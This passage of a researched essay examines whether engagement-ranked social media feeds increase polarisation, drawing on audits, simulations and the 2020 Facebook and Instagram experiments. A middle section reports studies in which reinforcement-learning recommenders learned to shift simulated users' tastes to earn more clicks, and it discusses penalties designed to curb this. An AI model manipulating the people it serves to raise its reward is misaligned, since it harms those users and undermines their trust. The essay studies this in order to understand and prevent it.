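A defender of engagement ranking can accept most of this evidence and answer that people like hostile posts. Economists often trust revealed preferences (what people's behaviour suggests they want) over stated preferences (what they say they want), because people lose little by saying something untrue. Some evidence supports this defence. Studies found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although critics had earlier claimed that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers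 there step by step.

The comparison with a chronological timeline rebuts part of this defence. Both timelines belong to the same person, so following hostile accounts cannot by itself explain the extra hostility. But that person may still welcome it. Someone may follow a columnist and enjoy only her angriest posts, for example. A chronological timeline would show him all her posts, while an engagement-based one would pick out the angry ones he prefers.

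The two timelines also draw on different posts, since Twitter's ranked feed included accounts that the user did not follow. Some of the difference that Milli and colleagues found may come from this wider pool. Epstein and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only posts from followed accounts. Comparing a ranked timeline with a chronological one could also understate the full effect of ranking, because years of ranked feeds have already affected the chronological timeline by influencing whom people follow and perhaps how authors write.

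People's stated preferences are more direct evidence. Participants in the Twitter audit wanted the political tweets in the engagement timeline less than those in the chronological one, which is hard to explain if the ranking only reflects what they would choose on reflection. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose the values they wanted to see in their feeds, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement ranking. Yet participants in the audit liked the engagement timeline slightly better overall, and ranking tweets by their own answers did not remove the attacks on their opponents.

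Removing toxic posts can also make people feel worse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid such posts from some of 664 users for six weeks and found that symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Hiding the same amount of harmless material had no such effect. People with filtered feeds felt lonelier, and most of the hidden toxic political posts with a clear slant came from their own side, so angry posts from friends or allies may give people a sense of company.

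Some people do seek out toxic material. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment in India, replaced personalised feeds with random ones and found that some users' past behaviour had led their personalised feeds to show them a lot of it. With a random feed, the users most interested in toxic posts shared 34% fewer of them. They could presumably have searched for more, but they largely shared what the feed showed them.

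## Whether ranking systems learn to change their users

The evidence on hostile posts mostly concerns tastes that users already have. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that software which maximises clicks will also change those tastes. He says that a better way to get clicks than showing people what they already like to click on is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), the Effective Altruism Forum user zdgroff quoted the passage and asked whether anyone could back it up.

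Ranking software can get more clicks from predictable users because it chooses what they see. Suppose one person clicks on half of all items, whatever the topic, while another clicks on 90% of items about her favourite cause and 10% of everything else. On an even mix, both click half the time. But software that knows the second person's taste can show her only items about her cause, and she will click on 90% of them.

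Russell thinks ranking systems are already learning to change their users. According to the New Statesman, he said in his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC that the algorithms aren't "particularly intelligent" but have learned to modify the user's mind. In a later statement to the US Senate, he listed the gradual reshaping of people into more predictable consumers among the risks from current AI.

### Accident, incentive and strategy

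The argument contains three claims that need separate evidence. First, a feed may change users by accident, as a season of westerns on television can give someone a taste for westerns. Second, it may have an incentive to change users, meaning that changing them would raise the number engineers train it to maximise. Third, it may have learned a strategy of selecting items for their later effect on the user.

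*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term in its title for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A recommender's inputs are its users and their clicks, so it can become more accurate either by predicting users better or by making them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues ask whether an incentive to cause such a shift exists, whether the training method would lead the software to detect it, and whether the software then acts on it. An incentive can exist for years without any effect if training never leads the software to detect it.

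*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering without assuming that software has intentions. The test is to compare the real system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations have no effect on people's tastes. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real system is exploiting its influence over users, which counts as user tampering. Researchers can build such a world in a simulation, but a platform can't observe one.

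### Ten visits to a feed

A made-up example shows why the time horizon matters. A platform can show a user either moderate or partisan items. She clicks on partisan items less often at first, but seeing them for one visit changes her tastes.

| | Clicks on first visit | Clicks on each later visit | Total over ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate items | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Partisan items | 0.4 | 0.8 | 7.6 |

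A one-step ranker, which maximises clicks on the current visit only, shows moderate items because they yield 0.5 expected clicks and the alternative yields 0.4. The user's tastes don't change, so it makes the same choice on every visit. A learner trained on total clicks over ten visits shifts the user's tastes, because doing so loses 0.1 clicks on the first visit and gains 0.3 on each of the other nine.

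The result holds even if her taste changes much more slowly. If she needed seven visits with partisan items before her clicks rose to 0.8, those items would still win by 5.2 clicks to 5.0, but they would lose if she needed eight.

Now suppose that she clicks on partisan items an average of 0.6 times on the first visit. The one-step ranker then shows them too, and her tastes change as a side effect. Because both rankers show her partisan items, an outside observer could not tell them apart. A feed full of partisan posts is therefore not evidence of a strategy to change her tastes.

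### Drift without any foresight

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the accidental version with tools from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback. They represent a user's opinion on a topic as a number x between 0 and 1. After each recommendation the opinion moves towards the stance r of the item:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α) × xₜ + α × rₜ

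Here α is the strength of the influence. The ranker shows items with r = 1 to users above 0.5 and items with r = 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach 0.84 and 0.16 after ten recommendations. The gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.69, even though the ranker only matches items to their current opinions.

The obvious remedy is to mix some random items into the feed. De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 users over 30 steps, repeated this 200 times, and found that adding more random items made users less polarised but also less engaged. The remedy may be fairly weak. If a fifth of the items are random, a user whose opinion stays above 0.5 sees an average stance of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so her opinion settles around 0.9 instead of 1. De Pasquale and colleagues prefer a ranker that must include several viewpoints but chooses items that fit the user's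 other tastes, which should reduce engagement less.

The trade-off depends on the assumption that people engage with content they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them, as the replies on X suggest. A platform could then show users plenty of content from the other side without losing engagement, but it might not be the kind that would moderate anyone's views.

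There is some evidence of accidental loops on real platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with a temporary content moderation campaign on one platform. The recommender learned from what users did during the campaign and changed the mix of categories in their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The study attributes this mainly to the software's adaptation and not to persuasion, so a lasting change in someone's feed doesn't necessarily show that the person has changed.

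Feedback loops can also harm the platform. Facebook (2021) described how a recommender can amplify some users' preferences, then tested a correction on a large video service. The correction lowered the rank of borderline nudity for people who had consistently seen a lot of it, and overall engagement rose by 2%. In this case the amplification was reducing engagement, which suggests it was more likely an accident than a result of the company's incentives.

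### Learners that exploit their influence

Researchers have trained software on simulated users to find out whether it can learn a strategy. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward in the long run.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows someone 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click on each source. A strongly left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever left-wing or right-wing users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

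The trained recommender treated left-wing users in three phases.

1. In roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed which kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, although few of them got clicks.
3. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing articles to a user who had become more left-wing.

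Right-wing users got the mirror image. The centrist user, whose tastes the recommender could not profitably change, mostly got centrist articles.

The arithmetic is similar to the ten-visit example. Each right-wing article shown to the strongly left-wing user reduces expected clicks by 0.3, so seven of them reduce expected clicks by 2.1. If they raised her click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to the 75% limit, the next 15 left-wing articles would bring in 5.25 extra clicks.

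Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative, which recommended sources at random for the first third of the sequence and then recommended only the most successful one. It earned similar rewards, yet the learner returned to the polarising strategy each time they retrained it. They consider this alarming because a safer policy could earn nearly as much. But manipulation therefore earned only slightly more, and on a real platform random variation could hide such a small gain. They deliberately chose a simple learning method that provably finds the best strategy eventually. The deep-learning versions that companies would use have no such guarantee.

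Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) built Russell's premise about predictability into the simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulation represents each user's tastes as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, and every user starts near 130. Users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy.

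In a simulation, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one part of the possible range. A short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less. A press summary from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, presents this as a discovery that certain recommenders "try to manipulate" people, although the study included no real users.

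Both studies show that a standard method can find and use a way of changing users that the designers built into the simulation. They don't show whether real people can be changed in this way. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the software would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will be like this. Real users may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their original tastes, and finds conditions under which the recommendations lose their direct influence in the long run. All these models represent opinions or interests and leave out dislike of the other side, so they bear only on ideological polarisation.

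### A penalty for shifting users

If training gives the software an incentive to shift users' tastes, engineers could change what they train it for. One idea is to model a user's tastes at the start and reward the software only for items that would have appealed to her then. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who later develops an interest in politics on her own would keep getting too little political content, because the model of her tastes would be out of date.

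Carroll and colleagues try to allow for such changes. They approximate a user's "natural" development by the tastes she would have acquired from a random feed. Their recommender maximises a sum of three terms:

E(current tastes) + ν₁ × E(initial tastes) + ν₂ × E(natural tastes)

Each E is the engagement the chosen items would get from someone with those tastes, and the weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the old and the natural tastes count. If the software pushes a user towards items she would not have liked with either her old or her natural tastes, it scores poorly on two of the three terms. With equal weights, the totals were as follows.

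| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without the penalty got the most engagement, but its users' original selves would have found its choices worthless. Adding the penalty largely corrected this, but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that had already switched to long-horizon training would notice it. Compared with the short-sighted recommender, the loss is only about 8%.

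A platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what each user saw and chose. Recommenders trained on this model behaved much like the ones in the table. But a real platform would still have to decide which changes in taste count as natural. A random feed is a strange baseline for that, and the penalty also applies to harmless changes, such as learning to enjoy jazz.

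*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes fixed limits on the size of each shift and on the total shift over time. It too measures shifts against a baseline, and acknowledges that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

### How far ahead real systems look

Most rankers probably don't look far enough ahead to learn a strategy like those in the simulations. X's published formula adds up predictions of how a user will respond to a single post. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), from Pinterest, notes that many methods still put immediate engagement before long-term return. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for recommendation as largely experimental. Even where companies use it, it may not look far ahead. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues write in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) that deployed systems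 such as OneRec in effect learn to agree with an existing ranker and don't optimise long-term reward.

There are exceptions, and some are large. *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers* (Ditum, 2019) quotes the Google researcher Minmin Chen on a YouTube algorithm called Reinforce: "We can really lead the users towards a different state". YouTube wanted the algorithm to expand people's tastes so that they would spend more time on the site. This gave YouTube an incentive to change its users, but not necessarily in the direction that Russell describes, because broader tastes would presumably make people harder to predict.

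*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Chinese video app Kuaishou trained a reinforcement learner directly on how soon people come back. Other models predict whether the user will watch, like, follow or comment, among other actions. Each time the user requests videos, the learner sets eight weights that combine these predictions into a score, and the app shows the six videos with the highest scores. The learner is rewarded mainly for a short gap before the next session, and each later gap counts 5% less than the one before. In a live test against an older method of setting the weights, people opened the app 0.45% more often after about 100 days. Kuaishou then kept the system in full use.

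This system is a long-horizon learner on a very large platform, so at least one real system has the incentive to change its users. However, it can adjust only eight settings. It can give more weight to predicted comments, for example, but it can't pick a run of right-wing videos for a left-wing user. Its advantage grew over the 100 days, which Cai and colleagues attribute to continued training, but changing habits among users could also explain the growth. The test did not measure users' tastes.

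Pinterest pursues return visits less directly, because they are rare, arrive late and have many causes. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of lasting engagement among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks. About 4% of them went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving items and following one item to the next predicted this change, but skimming many topics did not, once the researchers had allowed for how much each person had seen. The model's accuracy was modest. Given one person who became active and one who didn't, it correctly identified which was which 65 to 70% of the time.

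Pinterest's ranking system now gives an item credit for what the user does later in the same session, such as saving or downloading other items. Engagement and return visits rose in live tests, and the company uses these rewards in its home feed, search and notifications. But a session is a short time in which to change anyone's politics, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the link between deep engagement in a session and later return visits is a correlation.

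### Short-sighted software, far-sighted selection

A platform that trains all its rankers only on immediate reward might still end up with one that changes its users. Krueger and colleagues showed how this can happen with a small game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises its current reward by half a point, while cooperating raises its next reward by one point. A program trained only on the current reward should always defect, and programs trained in the ordinary way did.

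Krueger and colleagues then trained many such programs side by side. At regular intervals they replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Programs that happened to cooperate had collected more reward by the time they were compared, so they spread. In large populations the programs often ended up cooperating, even though each one was still trained to maximise only its current reward.

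Krueger and colleagues repeated the test in a toy news service, where showing people a topic always increased their interest in it and people who disliked the top article came back less often. Selection among 20 recommenders improved accuracy, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and sped up the change in who used the service. This suggests that recommenders could also end up with more predictable users by losing the unpredictable ones. The extra drift appeared only with recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. They had built the drift into the service, so the experiment shows only that selection increased it. Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier effects, removed most of the problem in the game but didn't work well in the news service.

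Platforms select rankers in a similar way when they run A/B tests and keep the version with more engagement. In the ten-visit example, engineers might test a ranker that shows partisan items for some unrelated reason. It would lose a test that covered one visit but win a ten-visit test by 7.6 to 5.0, and the engineers would adopt it without knowing why it won.

The strength of this selection depends on how long the tests last. *KuaiFormer* (2024) describes a test at Kuaishou that lasted a week and covered 10% of users. The company treats a gain of about 0.1% in viewing time as significant, so a ranker could win by changing its users only slightly. But the change would have to raise viewing time within the week. Engineers also test a limited number of versions, most of which differ in how well they predict. Selection for better predictions is therefore probably much stronger than selection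 for more predictable users.

### The dispute over evidence

Nobody who answered zdgroff's question cited a study in which a recommender made real people more predictable. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this, but doubted that current ones could. zdgroff's reasoning was that people's tastes are hard to change, so any gain in predictability would be tiny compared with random noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like.

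The commenter reallyeli offered a simpler explanation, which is that people click on extreme political content, so software that maximises clicks shows them more of it. They may become more extreme as a result, but the software would have shown them the same items even if they didn't. This corresponds to the version of the ten-visit example in which partisan items start at 0.6. The evidence on hostile posts fits this explanation well, since such posts tend to draw responses immediately.

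Others thought that zdgroff was asking for too much. Sam Clarke doubted that current models have goals at all, and argued that it doesn't matter whether they radicalise anyone "intentionally", because training may produce software that changes users if that is a good way to score well. Another commenter, nora, thought that people's preferences are probably malleable and that recommenders are probably powerful enough to detect this, which would create strong pressure towards Russell's outcome. Ozzie Gooen compared feeds to partisan news channels, which seem to change their audiences through prolonged exposure. zdgroff replied that most of the evidence on news channels was anecdotal, and that a recommender would get far more reward from clicks on all the videos it showed a viewer than from any change in that viewer.

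Clarke has a point for people worried about polarisation, because someone whom a feed has made more extreme is just as extreme if it happened by accident. But the explanation affects both the remedy and the forecast. If extreme posts win immediate clicks, engineers can lower their rank today, and a penalty on long-term shifts in users would miss much of the problem. If software gets more engagement by changing people, the danger should grow as companies train for longer horizons and as models get better at predicting how people respond. The same question arises for chatbots trained on users' approval.

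The thread also produced two ideas for experiments. zdgroff suggested giving one group of people a recommender and another group none, then placing both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. This would test whether the effect exists, but wouldn't identify its cause. reallyeli suggested having the software choose between an item that is likely to get a click and one that is less likely to get a click but polarises those who do click. If it kept choosing the second, it would be getting fewer clicks in exchange for changing its users. zdgroff expected his own experiment to find no effect, and thought such a result would be interesting only if the researchers had access to one of the real algorithms and data on a platform's scale.

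## How ranking changes what people post and whom they follow

A recommender can only choose among posts that people have written, and those people notice which posts do well. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that researchers focus on whether a ranked feed changes its readers and overlook how repeated ranking affects the supply of messages. The article is a commentary on misinformation with no new data, but its argument applies equally to hostile posts.

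1. The ranking gives some posts many more readers than others.
2. Authors look at their likes, shares and follower counts and learn what travels.
3. Some authors write more of what does well. Others keep their old style, lose readers and post less, and newcomers who already write in the successful style take their place.
4. The mix of posts changes for everyone on the platform, including people who never open the ranked feed.

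A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 political commentators post equally often, 80 of them calm and 20 harsh. Each month, 5% of the remaining calm ones give up posting calmly because their posts reach so few people. After a year, about 43 calm ones remain. If the other 37 have turned harsh, harsh commentators now write 57% of the posts. If the 37 have quit instead, harsh commentators write 32%. Even someone who follows all of them in a chronological feed would see the change.

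Clementson therefore thinks mixed results on short-term persuasion are compatible with serious risks to the information supply. Comparing readers with different feeds has the same weakness here as A/B tests, because both groups depend on the same people to write posts. Those writers are a better source of evidence.

### What likes teach

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, studied whether feedback changes how people write. According to the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, the study found that likes and shares "teach" people to express more outrage. People also pick up outrage from friends who express it, but those with politically moderate networks were particularly sensitive to likes and shares. This suggests that feedback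 can lead people to express outrage even if their friends rarely do.

The senior author, Molly Crockett, calls the amplification of outrage a clear consequence of a business model that optimises for engagement. The study is stronger evidence that likes teach people to express outrage than that the business model amplifies it. Readers would give some of those likes on a chronological feed too. Ranking strengthens the effect only if it shows outraged posts to more people, as the audit of Twitter's feed suggests it did.

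*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* supports the more general idea that people respond to social rewards. In four large datasets, people's posting patterns fitted models of reward learning first developed for animals. In an experiment, changing the rate of rewards changed how long people waited before posting. These results are about when people post, so we can't infer from them whether rewards make posts more hostile.

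### What parties told Facebook

The best-known evidence on professional authors comes from a leaked Facebook report, written by two of the company's researchers in April 2019, on what political parties thought of the 2018 formula that favoured comments and reshares. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes the report. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

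Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, also complained to Facebook in 2018 that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". His example was a BuzzFeed list mocking white people, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race.

The report is good evidence that parties made these complaints, since Facebook had little reason to invent them, but weaker evidence that the complaints were right. The 80% figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that attacks its opponents may prefer to blame an algorithm. BuzzFeed also had a grievance, because its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018.

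Outside data only partly support this account. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, examined Polish parties' public posts for a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) republished. Before 2018, a mix of positive and negative posts did well, but afterwards negative posts were more likely to be shared widely. However, the opposition party Civic Platform had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the political fighting took place elsewhere.

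In Spain, the share of insults and threats on public pages about politics rose by 43% in 15 months, according to a security firm that Hagey and Horwitz cite. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could explain the rise without any change in ranking.

Feeds can also become more negative without any party changing its tone. *Patterns of Negative Campaigning during the 2019 European Election* covers 8,153 Facebook posts by parties in twelve countries. The parties wrote fewer negative posts than positive or neutral ones, but people shared the negative ones more. It concludes that users and algorithms did more than the parties to create a negative campaign on Facebook. The study covers only one election, so it can't show whether the 2018 formula was responsible.

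The Polish case also shows how one kind of account can displace another. Razem, a small left-wing party, tried short videos and posts in groups, with limited success. Its social media manager said that most of the party's own voters would never see a post without "blood". By 2021 the far-right Confederation, formed in late 2018, had 664,000 followers, more than any other Polish party, although it had won only 7% of the vote in 2019. The head of its social media team called Facebook's formula a "hate algorithm" but gave the platform about 70% of the credit for the party's entry into parliament.

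Something similar may have happened in the United States. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study that found local Republican parties gained an advantage on Facebook from late 2018, even though local Democratic parties posted more often. The researchers said they could not identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

### A false picture of the other side

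Most people hardly post about politics, but readers may take political posts for a representative sample of public opinion. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online. In an article quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel puts their share of political tweets on Twitter at roughly 97%. He compares social media to a funhouse mirror that enlarges the loudest and most extreme voices.

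Suppose the most active tenth of users write 90% of the posts, and half of them hold extreme views, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Then 14% of all users hold extreme views (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1), but they write 46% of the posts (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1). A reader who judged users' views by the posts would think extreme views were more than three times as common as they are.

This distortion doesn't require engagement ranking, because a chronological feed also shows more posts from people who post more. Ranking can even reduce it, as X's does by lowering the score of an author's second and later posts. But a ranker that favours hostile posts will add another distortion.

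Readers also overestimate the outrage in individual posts. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote a message, then asked other people to judge the same messages. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported, especially if they spent a lot of time learning about politics on social media. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate how outraged the whole group was, how extreme it was, and how much the two sides disliked each other. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the counts of who posts, but they measured participants' beliefs about other people, not the participants' own hostility.

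Such beliefs matter because pernicious polarisation depends on how threatening each camp thinks the other is. Mistaken beliefs can also affect what people post. Someone who thinks that everyone on her side is furious may conclude that fury is normal and post angrily too. According to the University of Bath, a small, active group can also influence which policies political parties choose.

### Echo chambers on a simulated platform

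Whom people follow depends partly on whose posts reach them. To study this, Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simulated platform with 500 users, each played by a language model. Each user had a profile that included age, religion, party and interests, based on a respondent to a large American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user saw ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't. The user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

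Three familiar problems appeared. First, users mostly followed their own side. Larooij and Törnberg's index, which runs from −1 (all links within a party) to 1 (all links across parties), averaged −0.84, so about 92% of links stayed within a party. Second, the top tenth of users had 75 to 80% of all followers. Third, more partisan users attracted slightly more followers, although the correlation was 0.11 and was almost zero in one of the five runs.

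Larooij and Törnberg's basic version shows popular posts from strangers, which is a simple kind of engagement ranking, so their claim that these problems arose without a recommendation algorithm isn't quite right for that version. The chronological version, one of six changes they tested, is a fairer test of the claim.

| Change to the platform | Result |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in chronological order | The most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203. Party segregation did not fall, and extreme users gained influence. |
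| Favour posts with few reposts | The most-followed user had 132 followers. Segregation and the advantage of extreme users stayed the same. |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little changed. |
| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | The segregation index moved to −0.74 and extreme users lost much of their advantage, but attention became slightly more concentrated. |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Users followed and reposted more, but the network changed little. |
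| Hide biographies when users decide whom to follow | Little changed. |

Chronological order stopped popular posts from becoming more popular just because they were already popular, but users still chose their own side. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may have stood out more among ordinary ones, but did not test this. Favouring empathy and reasoning reduced segregation the most, yet one run of the unchanged platform also reached −0.74, so the improvement was modest compared with the variation between runs.

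The proposed explanation for the persistent segregation is that reposts build the network. A user sees a stranger's post because someone she follows has reposted it, and she may then follow the stranger. If people repost what stirs their partisan feelings, their followers discover the accounts that post it, and the next round of reposts spreads through a more partisan network.

Researchers can rerun a simulation like this with one rule changed, which outsiders can rarely do on a real platform. It can show that certain rules are enough to produce an outcome, but not that people follow those rules. For example, a language model that exaggerates how much partisans stick together would produce echo chambers under almost any feed. Larooij and Törnberg got the same broad patterns with two other language models, but all three might share that bias. The researchers describe their results as a starting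 point, and their simulation leaves out whether real users would enjoy the redesigned platforms or leave them.

### Two models of recommendation

Two studies from 2026 compare different kinds of recommendation. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates 500 users with simple numerical rules instead of language models. Each user has an opinion between −1 and 1, and only posts within 0.45 of that opinion can change it. A user at 0.2 who sees posts at 0.5, 0.1 and −0.6 ignores the last one and moves some way towards 0.3, the average of the other two. She may also unfollow the user who posted at −0.6 and follow someone whose recommended post is close to her own opinion.

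The platform recommends either posts with similar opinions or posts by people who share many connections with the user. When opinions and connections changed at comparable rates, recommending similar opinions tended to split the network into separate groups before opinions had moved far apart. When recommendations were based on shared connections, opinions usually moved far apart before the network split. Random recommendations could produce either order, depending on how quickly users changed their opinions.

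Without reposting, nearly all the networks that split up early still ended in agreement. Reposting left a substantial share of them with two or more opposing groups, because it kept disturbing the gradual movement towards a common view.

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) measured how much recommendation adds to polarisation. Its 100 users, again played by language models, discussed remote work and updated their opinions after each post they received. Some versions of the simulation added new connections at the start, while others showed each post to four additional users. Users could not choose whom to follow, so the simulation, unlike the model by Zhao and colleagues, provides little evidence about how people sort themselves into groups.

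Without recommendations, the variance of opinions, a measure of their spread that can be at most 1 here, ended at 0.64. Recommendations raised it by 0.05 to 0.12, partly because users saw more posts. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared the versions after equal numbers of views, the differences shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08.

They also tested how their language models reacted to single messages. After a message from the opposing side, the models moved further towards their own side in 27 to 40% of cases. Even a more moderate message from their own side made them more extreme about a fifth of the time. If real people react this way less often, the simulation exaggerates polarisation, with or without recommendations. Both studies measure opinions but not dislike of the other side.

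### The ranker as one cause among several

In all three simulations, division appeared even when the platform did not select posts for engagement. The findings on extreme YouTube channels suggested that users' own choices matter on real platforms too. In research cited by the University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector, only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. Posting, reposting and following could therefore divide people to some extent even without engagement ranking.

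The ranker can still speed up the process by giving partisan authors a larger audience, and its influence can last after someone turns it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found that people kept following accounts they had discovered through the ranked feed, so a chronological feed would still show them those accounts. Switching off engagement ranking could therefore help less than expected, even if ranking had caused much of the original problem.

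## What happens when real feeds are changed

Simulated users can respond to a feed only in the ways their designers or language models allow. Since 2020, researchers have tested how real people respond by changing the feeds of tens of thousands of randomly selected volunteers, then asking them about politics and the two main US parties. All the main experiments took place in the United States, most of them during a presidential election campaign.

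### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the first large experiments with 17 outside academics. Nearly 200,000 people volunteered after seeing an invitation in their feeds, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. The researchers preregistered their analyses, declaring what they would measure before they had the data, so they couldn't pick out the most striking results afterwards.

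In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed from late September to late December 2020, while others kept the usual ranking. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer posts with uncivil language or slurs. Their political attitudes and feelings about the parties did not detectably change. A companion experiment reduced the number of reshared posts, which Facebook's formula had once favoured heavily. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that this did not change political attitudes either.

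Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether echo chambers on Facebook polarise people. About half of what the median user saw came from friends, pages and groups with the same political leaning, and 15% came from the other side. For three months, the researchers lowered the rank of everything from like-minded sources for some of their 23,377 participants. Such posts made up 36% of these people's feeds, compared with 54% in the control group. Posts from politically neutral sources filled most of the space, and people saw less uncivil language. The researchers measured eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, and none changed detectably.

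Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of leaving the platforms entirely in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. About a quarter received $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay away for one week, so that both groups experienced leaving. People who left Facebook for longer knew less about recent news, though they may also have believed fewer false stories. They posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions, but they were about as likely to vote.

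Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.030 among those who left Instagram. Taken alone, the Facebook result would just pass the usual test of significance, which is that chance would produce a result that large less than 5% of the time. But Allcott and colleagues measured eight main outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would pass by chance. After they corrected for this, neither result was significant. In an earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, leaving Facebook reduced polarisation on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. Affective polarisation fell by 0.06, but this was not significant.

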